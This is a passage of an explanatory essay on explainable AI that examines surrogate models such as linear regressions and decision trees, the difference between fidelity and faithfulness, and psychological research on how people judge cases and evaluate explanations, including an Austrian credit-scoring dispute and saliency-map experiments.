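# Why people accept explanations that resemble their own reasoning, and how linear regression and decision trees stand in for complex models

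## What it means to accept an explanation, and what a surrogate model is

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to give people usable explanations of why a computer system produced a particular output. When a model is too complicated for anyone to follow, researchers often build a much simpler one that gives similar outputs and show people that instead. The simpler model, called a surrogate, is often a linear regression, which adds up weighted factors, or a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions. Both resemble how people already judge cases, which is a large part of their appeal, but it is less clear whether this resemblance makes them good explanations.

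An Austrian dispute over a phone contract shows the difficulty. A mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet explained her score by saying that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the score came about. The Vienna court that had to enforce the ruling also noticed that the information CK received, including the score, showed her credit standing to be very good, even though she had been refused as a poor risk.

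The Court of Justice of the European Union did not itself establish that mismatch in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), but it ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation therefore has to be simple enough to follow and true to the process, but nothing guarantees that a single account can be both.

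### The people and the models

CK is the explainee, Sokol and Flach's (2021) term in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* for the person who receives an explanation and has to make sense of it. She is also a stakeholder, a wider term for anyone who uses a system's decisions, is affected by them or is responsible for them. The phone operator and the credit company are stakeholders too.

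The target model is the complex model whose outputs need explaining. A surrogate model is a simpler model that someone fits to those outputs and shows to people in place of the target model. To fit it, the builder runs many inputs through the target model, records the outputs, and adjusts the simpler model until its own outputs match the record as closely as possible. The builder doesn't use real outcomes, such as whether a customer paid her bills, so the surrogate copies the target model's mistakes too.

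A global surrogate approximates the target model across its whole range. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) gives the example of using one decision tree to approximate a neural network or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), which might help experts spot a systematic bias. A local surrogate approximates the target model only around one case. Its builder might create slightly altered copies of CK's file, run each through the target model, and fit the simple model to those results alone. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, warns that such explanations depend on how the builder generates the neighbouring cases and hold only near the case in question. An earlier paper on the same tool, *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023), assumes that the surrogate matches the target well, and calls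 this assumption reasonable for local surrogates.

"Equal weighting" is itself a small model that scores each factor and averages the scores. It was the only model CK had, although nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone fitted it to the assessment behind the refusal.

### Five properties that people run together

A person accepts an explanation when they treat it as good enough and stop asking questions. Acceptance describes behaviour, and researchers often cite the need for it. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) opens with an invented researcher who pleads that doctors will not accept a bare prediction from a neural network. Lipton then complains that few people have asked doctors exactly what they want. Sokol and Flach report one definition, which they find somewhat vague, in which explanations answer "why" questions until no more can be asked. But people stop asking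 for many reasons, including running out of time.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whatever the model did. An explanation can be plausible and still not end the questions: equal weighting is a perfectly believable way to score credit, and CK went on litigating. Nonsense, on the other hand, can pass. In the experiment behind *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people labelled items with help from a highly accurate classifier, and they reported the same trust in it whether its explanations tracked its workings or were random. They did follow its recommendations more often when the explanations were real, so their behaviour registered a difference that the questionnaire missed. (Trust in a system is also not quite the same thing as acceptance of an explanation.)

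Papers define plausibility differently. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". By that definition, an explanation that resembles human reasoning is more or less automatically plausible, and no experiment is needed to show it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility by how convincing people find the explanation, which leaves open whether resemblance is what convinces them.

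Understanding goes further because it lets an explainee apply what they learned to a case the explanation didn't cover. Sokol and Flach propose testing for it by asking questions, as schools do. They distinguish it from simulatability, which is whether a person can work out a model's output for a given input by following the model. Someone can trace every step correctly without knowing why the steps are there.

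*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that plausible explanations can satisfy people without helping them understand. In the study, 189 people in three groups of 63 chose the best ages at which to claim US Social Security pensions, first in ten practice scenarios and then in ten test scenarios without help. During practice, one group read informative explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payments. Another group read "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but add no information, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third group saw only the right answers. The two groups that read explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. On the test, the informative group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years,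 compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group that saw no explanations.

The result is a little weaker than it looks. The difference between informative explanations and no explanations was statistically significant for the bonus money people earned for accuracy, but not for error. Two of the three statements in the satisfaction score were about enjoying the agent, not about its explanations. Still, the placebic group got no measurable benefit from its explanations and was no less satisfied.

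Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe it as an accuracy score, so a surrogate that agrees with the target model on 90 cases out of 100 has a fidelity of 90%. A person can fully understand a surrogate that has low fidelity. CK, for example, could have understood equal weighting completely, applied it to her own file and arrived at a very good rating. If the Vienna court has the facts right, the real assessment produced the opposite. A tree with thousands of branches, on the other hand, might copy its target almost perfectly and be of no use to any reader.

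An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports how the target model reached its output. Suppose one program tests whether a whole number is even by checking its last digit, and another divides the number by two and checks for a remainder. They always agree, so either would be a surrogate for the other with perfect fidelity, but "it checked the last digit" is false of the program that divides. Fidelity guarantees faithfulness only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They say researchers rely on this assumption, often without stating it, and leave its merits for later discussion. They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since an approximation loses information by definition, and prefer to measure faithfulness by degrees.

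An explanation can give good reasons for an answer without being faithful to the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, which says that an argument that solves the task correctly is independent of how the target model made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether people perform better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what the model relied on. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction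 that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model works.

### Linear, additive, monotonic

Four mathematical terms describe what simple models can and cannot copy.

A function is linear if equal steps in an input always change the output by equal amounts. With one input, it has the form f(x) = b + wx, where b is a starting value and w is a fixed weight. A second input y has its own weight v, giving f(x, y) = b + wx + vy. Equal weighting is the special case in which the weights are the same.

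A function is additive if it is a sum of separate contributions from each input, as in f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y). Every linear function is additive, but the contributions can have any shape, so x² + y² is additive without being linear.

A model is not additive when its inputs interact, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Suppose a made-up risk score is x + y + 3xy, where x = 1 for a patient who has drunk alcohol and y = 1 for one who has taken a sedative. Alcohol alone scores 1, the sedative alone scores 1, and the two together score 5. A list of separate contributions can't convey this interaction, because the extra 3 belongs to neither input. Heat maps, which colour each part of an input by its importance, have the same limitation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the case for heat maps assumes independent contributions, an assumption they decline to endorse.

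A function is monotonic if its output never reverses direction as one input rises and the others stay fixed. Linear functions are always monotonic, and so is the alcohol score, despite its interaction. The function x³ is monotonic but not linear, because it always rises, but at an uneven rate. Lipton notes that some researchers offer monotonic models as interpretable ones, and that people can explain their actions even though they are not monotonic.

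### A model of risk from temperature

A small invented model can illustrate these terms. It takes d, the number of degrees by which a patient's temperature differs from normal, and returns a risk score f(d) = d².

| Deviation from normal (degrees) | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The model is not linear, because going from 0 to 1 degree above normal adds one point and going from 1 to 2 adds three. It is not monotonic either. As temperature rises from two degrees below normal to two degrees above, the score falls from 4 to 0 and then rises back to 4. With only one input, the model has no interactions. Its shape is plausible, since hospital early warning charts also score a normal observation as zero and give more points as readings move away from normal.

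Nobody needs a surrogate for d², but it makes a useful test because anyone can compare a surrogate's predictions with the true values. No straight line passes through those five points, and a decision tree has to split the temperature range into intervals to follow them.

A nurse could state the whole model in one sentence: the further the temperature is from normal, in either direction, the worse. If we ignore the minus sign, the scores run 0, 1, 4, so the model is monotonic in distance from normal, though not in temperature. A non-monotonic model therefore need not be hard to understand, since it may only have been described in terms of an awkward quantity.

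### Explanation as reasoning

What the nurse brings to the formula is the subject of Sokol and Flach's account. They define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, and compress the definition into a line that looks like an equation:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The bar means "given". The line lists what has to be in place and isn't meant to be calculated. Transparency is information about how the model works, background knowledge is what the explainee already knows, and reasoning is what someone does with the two together. In the paper's example, an object falling off a table is entirely transparent, but how much an onlooker understands depends on how much physics they know. The same is true of the temperature formula. Someone who knows what squaring does, and knows that being too cold is dangerous, as a fever is, can work out why −2 and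 2 get the same score. To someone without the medical knowledge, the 4 on the left looks like a mistake.

Sokol and Flach's account explains why "simple" models are simple only under certain conditions. They count a linear model as transparent if it has a reasonable number of inputs, but the explainee still has to know what a coefficient means, whether the inputs share a scale, and how correlated inputs affect the weights. Someone who knows how to read a decision tree can understand a shallow one without further explanation, but not a deep one, even though every branch is visible. Their remedy is to have the explainer, in this case an algorithm, do the reasoning instead of the explainee. The algorithm can search the tree for a similar case with a different outcome and show only that case.

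By this standard, acceptance is not enough. Sokol and Flach note that a justification can tell people why a decision is correct without giving the logic behind it, which leaves them nothing to apply elsewhere. The equation lacks a term for whether the transparent part is true of the target model, so an explainee with the right background knowledge can reason correctly from a surrogate that does not match the model. Sokol and Flach do warn that methods which explain a finished model from outside can produce low-fidelity explanations.

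### The argument for familiar stand-ins

The practice of showing people linear models and decision trees in place of complex models rests on a five-line argument.

1. People reason about cases in a few simple ways: they apply a rule, compare the case with one they know, or weigh the evidence for and against. (These elementary steps are basic inference mechanisms.)
2. People accept explanations that resemble this reasoning.
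3. Linear models and decision trees resemble it.
4. Builders can fit linear models and decision trees to complex models.
5. Therefore linear models and decision trees can serve as explanations of complex models.

Premises 1 and 2 are psychological claims that only experiments on people can settle. Convention supports premise 3. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the small set of models the field recognises as interpretable, and adds that they are "considered" easy for humans to understand. This shows what researchers think, but it doesn't test whether the people receiving explanations find these models easy to understand. Premise 4 is true but nearly trivial, since a fitting procedure always returns something. A more useful version would specify how high the fidelity is and over which cases.

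The four premises nearly establish the conclusion if "serve as" means that people will accept the stand-in and stop asking questions. They don't establish it if "serve as" means that people can learn from the stand-in how the target model reached its output, because premises 1 to 3 are about the explainee and premise 4 is about outputs. That reading would also need something like the model assumption. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should instead build interpretable models when the stakes are high.

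## How people reason when they judge a case

The argument for familiar stand-ins starts from the claim that people judge cases in a few simple ways, such as weighing evidence or applying a rule. Psychologists have studied this since the mid-twentieth century, usually by giving someone the same kinds of information about many cases and then looking for a formula that predicts their answers. Formulas that add up weighted factors often predict people's answers well, and so do short lists of yes-or-no questions. Showing that anyone actually reasons in either way is much harder, because different procedures can give the same answers.

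### Weighing cues

Psychologists call a piece of information that someone might use in a judgment a cue. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, set out a way to estimate how much weight a clinician gives to each cue. The clinician rates a set of people from written profiles, each made up of the same k scores. A researcher then fits the formula

J = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

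where J is the predicted rating, the x's are the scores, and the w's are weights chosen so that the predicted ratings follow the clinician's ratings as closely as possible. It doesn't matter whether the ratings are correct. The formula is a surrogate model whose target is a person.

Hoffman illustrated the method with two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. They rated the same profiles again several days later so that he could measure their consistency. The best linear formula had a correlation of 0.95 with one judge's ratings and 0.83 with the other's. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) The judges' correlations with their own earlier ratings were only 0.88 and 0.84. Once Hoffman allowed for that inconsistency, the formula accounted for practically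 all the variation in the first judge's ratings but left about 18% of the variation in the second's unexplained.

He also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each mattered to them. The second judge's points agreed well with the fitted weights, but the first judge's agreed less well, even though the formula predicted that judge almost perfectly.

Another of his examples, Psychologist D, rated how sociable people were and described his method at length. He said he looked for an overall pattern. One pair of scores, for instance, mattered only if both were quite high or quite low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied some scores together and gave extreme scores more weight. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with D's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain linear formula. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of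 themselves as more complex than they are, but he admitted that he was generalising from one person. The result also shows only that Hoffman's version of D's method predicted no better than the linear formula, and another formula based on patterns might have done better.

In a larger test, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. They worked from 861 profiles, each with 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who had collected the data, chose this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern across the scores and that adding them up would work poorly.

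Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgments, then compared the judgments and the model's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the models' predictions averaged 0.31. 86% of the models were more accurate than the clinicians they were fitted to. Goldberg thought this was because clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, so unlike a formula, they don't always give the same answer to the same profile.

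His equation for the difference shows what the models gained and lost:

model's accuracy − clinician's accuracy = G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how well a linear model predicts the clinician's judgments, Rₑ is how well a linear model predicts the true diagnosis, and G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. C is the correlation between the two models' errors, so it measures what the clinician gets right that a linear model cannot express. The averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. With these numbers the first term is about 0.07 and the second about 0.05, so the model is ahead of the clinician by less than 0.03. It is ahead because it discards a lot of noise along with a smaller amount of real insight.

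The average of all 29 clinicians' judgments supports this reading. It correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a linear model of it reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model had little left to improve. Ganzach (1995) later reanalyzed Meehl's data in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*. Models that accounted for the scatter of scores within a profile fitted the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model did, so the clinicians were at least partly right to say that they used patterns.

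### Why almost any sum works

If linear models succeed because they capture a judge's personal weights, then models with arbitrary weights should do worse. Dawes and Corrigan tested this, as Dawes (1979) reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An improper linear model is one whose weights were not optimised to predict the outcome. Dawes and Corrigan put all the cues on a common scale, gave each weight the correct sign, and drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tested equal weights. The table shows the correlation of each set of predictions with the true outcome.

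| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

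On average, random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every task. The exact weights in a linear model matter little as long as their signs are right. Dawes gives the example of x + 2y and 2x + y, which have a correlation of 0.80 even when x and y are unrelated. The ratings of someone who cares twice as much about x as about y will therefore be fairly similar to those of someone with the opposite priorities.

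The ellipse task best shows why a good linear fit is weak evidence of linear thinking. The experimenters set the value of each ellipse with the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, its eccentricity and how grey it was. Every term is an interaction between two cues, so no cue contributes on its own. Yet adding the three cues gave predictions that correlated 0.97 with the true values. A linear regression would therefore closely fit the judgments of someone who had learned the formula perfectly, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that this person was adding the cues.

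Dawes thought that sums work so well because people are good at choosing and coding cues, though bad at combining them. People code a cue so that higher values predict a higher outcome whatever the other cues are, and he calls a cue that can be scaled this way conditionally monotone. The nurse who thinks in terms of distance from normal temperature has coded temperature this way, which makes a straight line a much better approximation.

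A study of bank loan officers shows how much the coding of the inputs matters. The officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt from five financial ratios, and 77% of them were more accurate than the linear models fitted to their predictions. Dawes reports that Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and refitted the models to the same predictions. After the rescaling, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers.

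### Predicting a judge without describing the judge

Hoffman wrote at the outset that even if a model predicted a judge perfectly, nobody could conclude that they had discovered the judge's mental process. Suppose that X + Y predicts someone's ratings, where both cues are positive numbers. Then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them exactly as well, because the two expressions are equal, although one involves a single addition and the other involves squaring, multiplying and taking a root. Nobody could tell from the ratings which calculation the person performed, or whether they performed either. Hoffman compared this with calcite and aragonite, which are both calcium carbonate. A chemist who analyses only their composition will miss the difference in crystal structure that a mineralogist would find. He borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy for a mathematical description that accounts for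 some properties of a judgment but leaves open how completely or accurately it represents the underlying process. Dawes later described Hoffman as saying that judges do not compute a weighted average, but Hoffman claimed only that a model's fit cannot establish whether they do.

Hoffman's formulas are surrogates with high fidelity and unknown faithfulness. Much of the evidence that people "reason linearly" likewise consists of surrogates that psychologists fitted to people. It is therefore not independent proof that a linear surrogate for a computer model resembles human thought. The resemblance might be only that linear models approximate both people and the computer model.

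The regression weights can also be misleading. In one of Hoffman's examples, a cue has no correlation with the judgments but is correlated with another cue that does. The regression gives the first cue a weight of −0.57, and would do so even if the judge had never seen it. Hoffman preferred to multiply each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgments and divide the result by the square of the model's overall correlation. This reduces the first cue's share to zero, but it corrects the description of the judge's reasoning only if the judge was adding up the cues.

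### Checking a few conditions in order

A rival tradition proposes that people usually don't add up the evidence. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) described a procedure called take-the-best and illustrated it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. If someone recognises only one of the cities, they choose it. If they recognise both, they start with the cue they consider most reliable, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league. If they know of a team in only one of the cities, they choose that city and stop. Otherwise they go on to the next most reliable cue, and if no cue separates the cities, they guess.

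This differs from weighing because later cues can't override an earlier one. If the football-team cue favours one city, five weaker cues favouring the other make no difference. Psychologists call such a procedure non-compensatory. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's computer simulations, take-the-best was at least as accurate as its competitors, including multiple regression, while using less information. The simulations show that a mind could do well with this procedure, but not whether people use it.

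Take-the-best compares two things, while a fast-and-frugal tree judges a single case. It is a decision tree in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike (2008) studied it as one of a family of simple heuristics in *Categorization with limited resources*. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested a procedure of this form on bail decisions in two courts. It predicted the decisions better than a more complex model that weighed and combined the relevant information, as due process would require. The courts appeared to be "passing the buck", since they relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, which were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

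A tree using these cues would work as follows:

1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions? If yes, make a punitive decision and stop. If no, go on.
2. Did the previous bench refuse bail or impose conditions? If yes, make a punitive decision and stop. If no, go on.
3. Did the police do so? If yes, make a punitive decision. If no, grant unconditional bail.

A magistrate who follows the tree makes a punitive decision after one question if the prosecution opposes the defendant, however favourable the rest of the file is. A second magistrate might read the whole file, give one point for each "yes" to the tree's three questions, and make a punitive decision whenever the total is at least one. The second magistrate is adding equally weighted cues and comparing the sum with a threshold, yet the two agree on all eight possible combinations of answers. Hoffman's warning therefore applies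 to trees as much as to sums. Even when a tree predicts a court's decisions, the court may have reached them by adding up cues.

Critics also questioned whether the tree had been compared fairly with the weighing model. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) cite the psychologist Bröder, who pointed out that Dhami's heuristic could use any number of cues, while the weighing model had to use all of them. They ran their own comparison on 639 files from two traffic judges in an Israeli city, building each model on half of the files and testing it on the other half, 50 times over. When they kept Dhami's setup but gave the weighing model better weights, it did significantly better than the heuristic. When they tuned both models, the difference was no longer significant. The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighing model used between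 six and nine.

Neither model was a very good predictor of the judges' decisions, but the heuristic did well for such a short procedure. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the weighing model was at best slightly more accurate. One judge also seemed to react to combinations of facts. This judge gave a heavier punishment to 89% of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court, compared with 46% of Arab defendants who appeared, 49% of Jewish defendants who were absent and 45% of Jewish defendants who were present. Neither ethnicity nor absence made much difference alone, so adding their separate effects could not reproduce these figures. The other judge's decisions showed no such interactions.

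Another criticism is that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already ranked the cues by reliability. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, cite a calculation that ranking nine cues for 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons. They reply that nobody has to do this alone, because people can learn the order from others or inherit it through culture and evolution. This is reasonable for doctors, who learn in training what to check first, but less convincing for a person who meets an unfamiliar type of case.

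### Expecting steady trends

Clinical studies provide little evidence about how people handle relationships that change direction, because researchers mostly remove such relationships before the analysis begins. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, noted that researchers code or recode the cues in the linear models used in these studies so that each has a monotonic relationship with the outcome, and ignore interactions that would reverse that relationship.

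In function-learning experiments, a participant sees a value of one quantity, perhaps as the length of a bar, predicts the value of another, and then sees the right answer. After many rounds, the experimenter can tell what relationship the person has learned. Brehmer (1974), in *Hypotheses about Relations between Scaled Variables in the Learning of Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, argued that people try out relationships in a typical order. They first try the hypothesis that more of one quantity means more of the other, then that more means less. If neither straight line fits, they try curves that change direction. People can therefore learn a U-shaped relationship, but they usually need more evidence before they consider it.

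DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained people on the middle of a range and then asked about values on either side of it. Some participants learned a straight line, and others learned a curve, including one that rose and then fell. Those who learned a curve reproduced the trained part well enough, but outside it their answers tended to continue in roughly straight lines. In the model that DeLosh and colleagues proposed, people recall the nearest examples they know and extend a line through them. This combines comparing cases with expecting a steady trend, and it can produce a curve where examples are plentiful and a line where there are none.

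In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) arranged learners in chains. The first person learned from examples chosen by the experimenters, then gave answers without feedback. Each person's answers became the next person's examples. The chains started with a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. Most ended with a rising line, whatever they started with.

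The chains are strong evidence of a preference for rising straight lines, but they exaggerate its effect on any one person. If every learner flattens a curve slightly, the curve can disappear over several learners even though each reproduced most of what they saw. The tasks also involve quantities people know little about. A nurse already knows, without dozens of rounds of feedback, that a temperature can be dangerously high or dangerously low. Someone without that knowledge will probably assume a steady trend.

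### Evidence about the process, and the effect of expertise

To learn how people reach a judgment, researchers need more than the judgment itself. They can record which cues people ask to see, and in what order. They can time the answers too. Someone who stops at the first decisive cue should answer faster when that cue comes early, while someone who always weighs every cue should take about the same time regardless. Researchers can also ask people how they decided, but Hoffman's judges show that relying on such accounts is risky, and both traffic judges declined to discuss their methods.

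Leiser and Schatzberg summarise several laboratory studies of this kind. In one, people who predicted share performance in a simulated stock market looked first at cues that were reliable and often distinguished between companies. In another, participants kept practising the same judgments long after they had learned them. Their response times suggested that they had begun treating combinations of features as single cues, which they checked one after another. A person can therefore respond to complicated patterns while following a short list of rules, because one cue can combine several features. Comparisons of individual participants have also found that some stop checking cues early and others use all of them.

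These measurements also have limits. A record of what someone looked at doesn't show how they combined it, and researchers use further models to interpret response times. But the measurements can rule out some possibilities. Someone who never opened a cue didn't weigh it, whatever coefficient a regression assigns to it. Leiser and Schatzberg also cite a review by Bröder and Newell concluding that psychologists may have overestimated the mental effort of weighing information, and that much of the effort goes into finding it. If so, the same person might check one or two facts when they have to search for them, but weigh a dozen when all are on the page.

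Practice and working conditions seem to matter more than any fixed difference between professionals and laypeople. People under time pressure consider fewer cues. Decision makers often ignore interactions between cues, but according to Leiser and Schatzberg, they are less likely to when they regularly learn the outcome and care about it. One of the studies they cite for this took place at a racetrack. Traffic judges have a heavy caseload, a few minutes for each file, and no clear measure of whether a sentence was right, so even with their experience they have little reason to develop elaborate rules.

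Professional training can also distort the weights. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, compared linear models of Meehl's clinicians with a linear model of the actual diagnoses, and found that the clinicians gave far too much weight to signs of pathology. Experts do have a clear advantage in knowing what to look for. Dawes writes that a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a weaker expert but knows which ones to consider. He also describes a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

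## Why people accept explanations that resemble their own reasoning

Anyone who chooses a linear model or a decision tree as an explanation because it resembles human reasoning assumes that the resemblance makes people accept it. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common observation in research on what users want. Some of the support comes from Kim and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, and showed them mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. The users preferred the ones that pointed out parts of the bird, such as its beak or wings, as a birdwatcher might.

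Twenty interviews can't show what caused the preference. An explanation that points to a beak is more specific than a coloured blur over half the bird, and it gives the user something to check. An explanation that resembles human reasoning may also agree with what people already believe, be easier to read, mention a purpose, or sound like something a person would say. Any of these could make people accept it, and they don't all favour linear models and decision trees. Researchers rarely measure acceptance itself. They ask people how satisfied they are, have them choose between two explanations, or test what they think the system did. People can respond to any of these and still have questions.

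### Assuming that the system thinks as we do

When people know nothing about a stranger's preferences, they tend to assume the stranger shares their own. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) proposed in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people treat AI systems the same way. Before seeing an explanation, people expect the system to decide as they would. They then compare the explanation with the one they would have given, and revise their beliefs about what the system decided based on how well the two match.

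The theory covers saliency maps, which are heat maps showing the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a toaster as a quill, and someone who hasn't seen the label has to guess whether it was "toaster" or "quill". The theory divides this guess into five steps.

1. The person starts with a belief about how likely each label is. Yang and colleagues estimated this from the guesses of people who saw no explanation.
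2. For each label, the person imagines which part of the photo they would point to if they had to justify it. Yang and colleagues estimated this by asking other people to draw around the relevant region.
3. The person compares the system's map with their own map for each label. If eᵢ is the value of pixel i in the system's map and mᵢ is its value in the person's map, their similarity is s = Σeᵢmᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² · √Σmᵢ²). This is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
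4. The person turns each similarity into a likelihood, λ·exp(−λ(1 − s)), which falls off exponentially as the maps become less alike. The number λ sets how steeply it falls. The psychologist Roger Shepard had found this kind of decline in how readily people generalise from one thing to another.
5. The person combines the starting belief with the likelihoods by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

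With only two labels, the last two steps reduce to one line:

new odds of "quill" = old odds × exp(λ[s(quill) − s(toaster)])

In an invented example, the person starts out 30% confident that the classifier chose "quill", which is odds of 3 to 7. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to their own explanation for "quill" and 0.3 to their explanation for "toaster", and λ is 4. The odds are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the person ends up 76% confident that the classifier chose "quill". Only the difference between the two similarities matters, so a map that resembles both explanations equally doesn't change their belief, however closely it resembles them.

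Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images and ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies pictures. The network had labelled 30 of the images correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants saw the true label and a wrong one, and guessed which one the network had chosen. One group of 41 saw only the images, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps. Two other groups made the drawings, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the wrong ones.

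Without maps, people guessed 73% of the time that the network had chosen the true label, but it had done so for only 34% of the images. The maps raised the accuracy of their guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right. For 33 of the 89 images, people did worse with the map than without it. The theory reproduced this pattern, including the cases where maps misled people. Across the images, the accuracy it predicted had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy.

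Part of that correlation probably comes from people's starting beliefs, which Yang and colleagues measured and put into the model. A fairer test of the comparison step is to remove it, and the model did worse without it by a statistically significant margin. The model also did worse when they replaced the similarity formula with a plain sum of pixel differences, or dropped the rule that more similarity always counts for more. This is good evidence that people judge an explanation by comparing it with their own.

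The evidence for the first part of the theory is weaker. People may have guessed the true label because they assumed that the network sees as they do, or because they expected a modern classifier to be accurate. On pictures that people find easy, both assumptions lead to the same guess. The drawings are also a less direct measure than they seem, because participants marked what they believed "the robot attended to" only for the wrong labels. For the true labels, the instructions told them to enclose the object.

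If the theory is right, a builder who selected explanations for their resemblance to human reasoning would remove a useful warning. When a map highlights a strange part of the picture, viewers can see that it differs from their own explanation of the right answer, so they know the network may have made a mistake. Without that warning, they would go on assuming that the system agreed with them.

### Agreeing with what people already believe

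An explanation can resemble someone's reasoning in form, by adding up factors or following a rule as they would, or in content, by mentioning the factors they think matter. The explanations in Yang and colleagues' experiment were all saliency maps, so they differed in content but hardly in form. The case for linear models and decision trees depends mostly on resemblance in form.

Whether people believe a conclusion can influence their judgment of an argument more than whether the argument is valid. In 1983, the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether the conclusions of arguments followed from the premises. People accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Judging an explanation of a decision is a different task, but a similar bias would lead people to accept a bad explanation that mentions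 the factors they expect and reject a good one that doesn't.

People also check an explanation against things they know that it doesn't mention. Someone who reads "if there was a lightning storm there was a forest fire", and then learns that there was a storm, will usually conclude there was a fire. In a 1989 experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne, far fewer people drew this conclusion after also reading "if there were dry leaves on the forest floor there was a forest fire". Later researchers found the same effect when people thought of the missing condition themselves.

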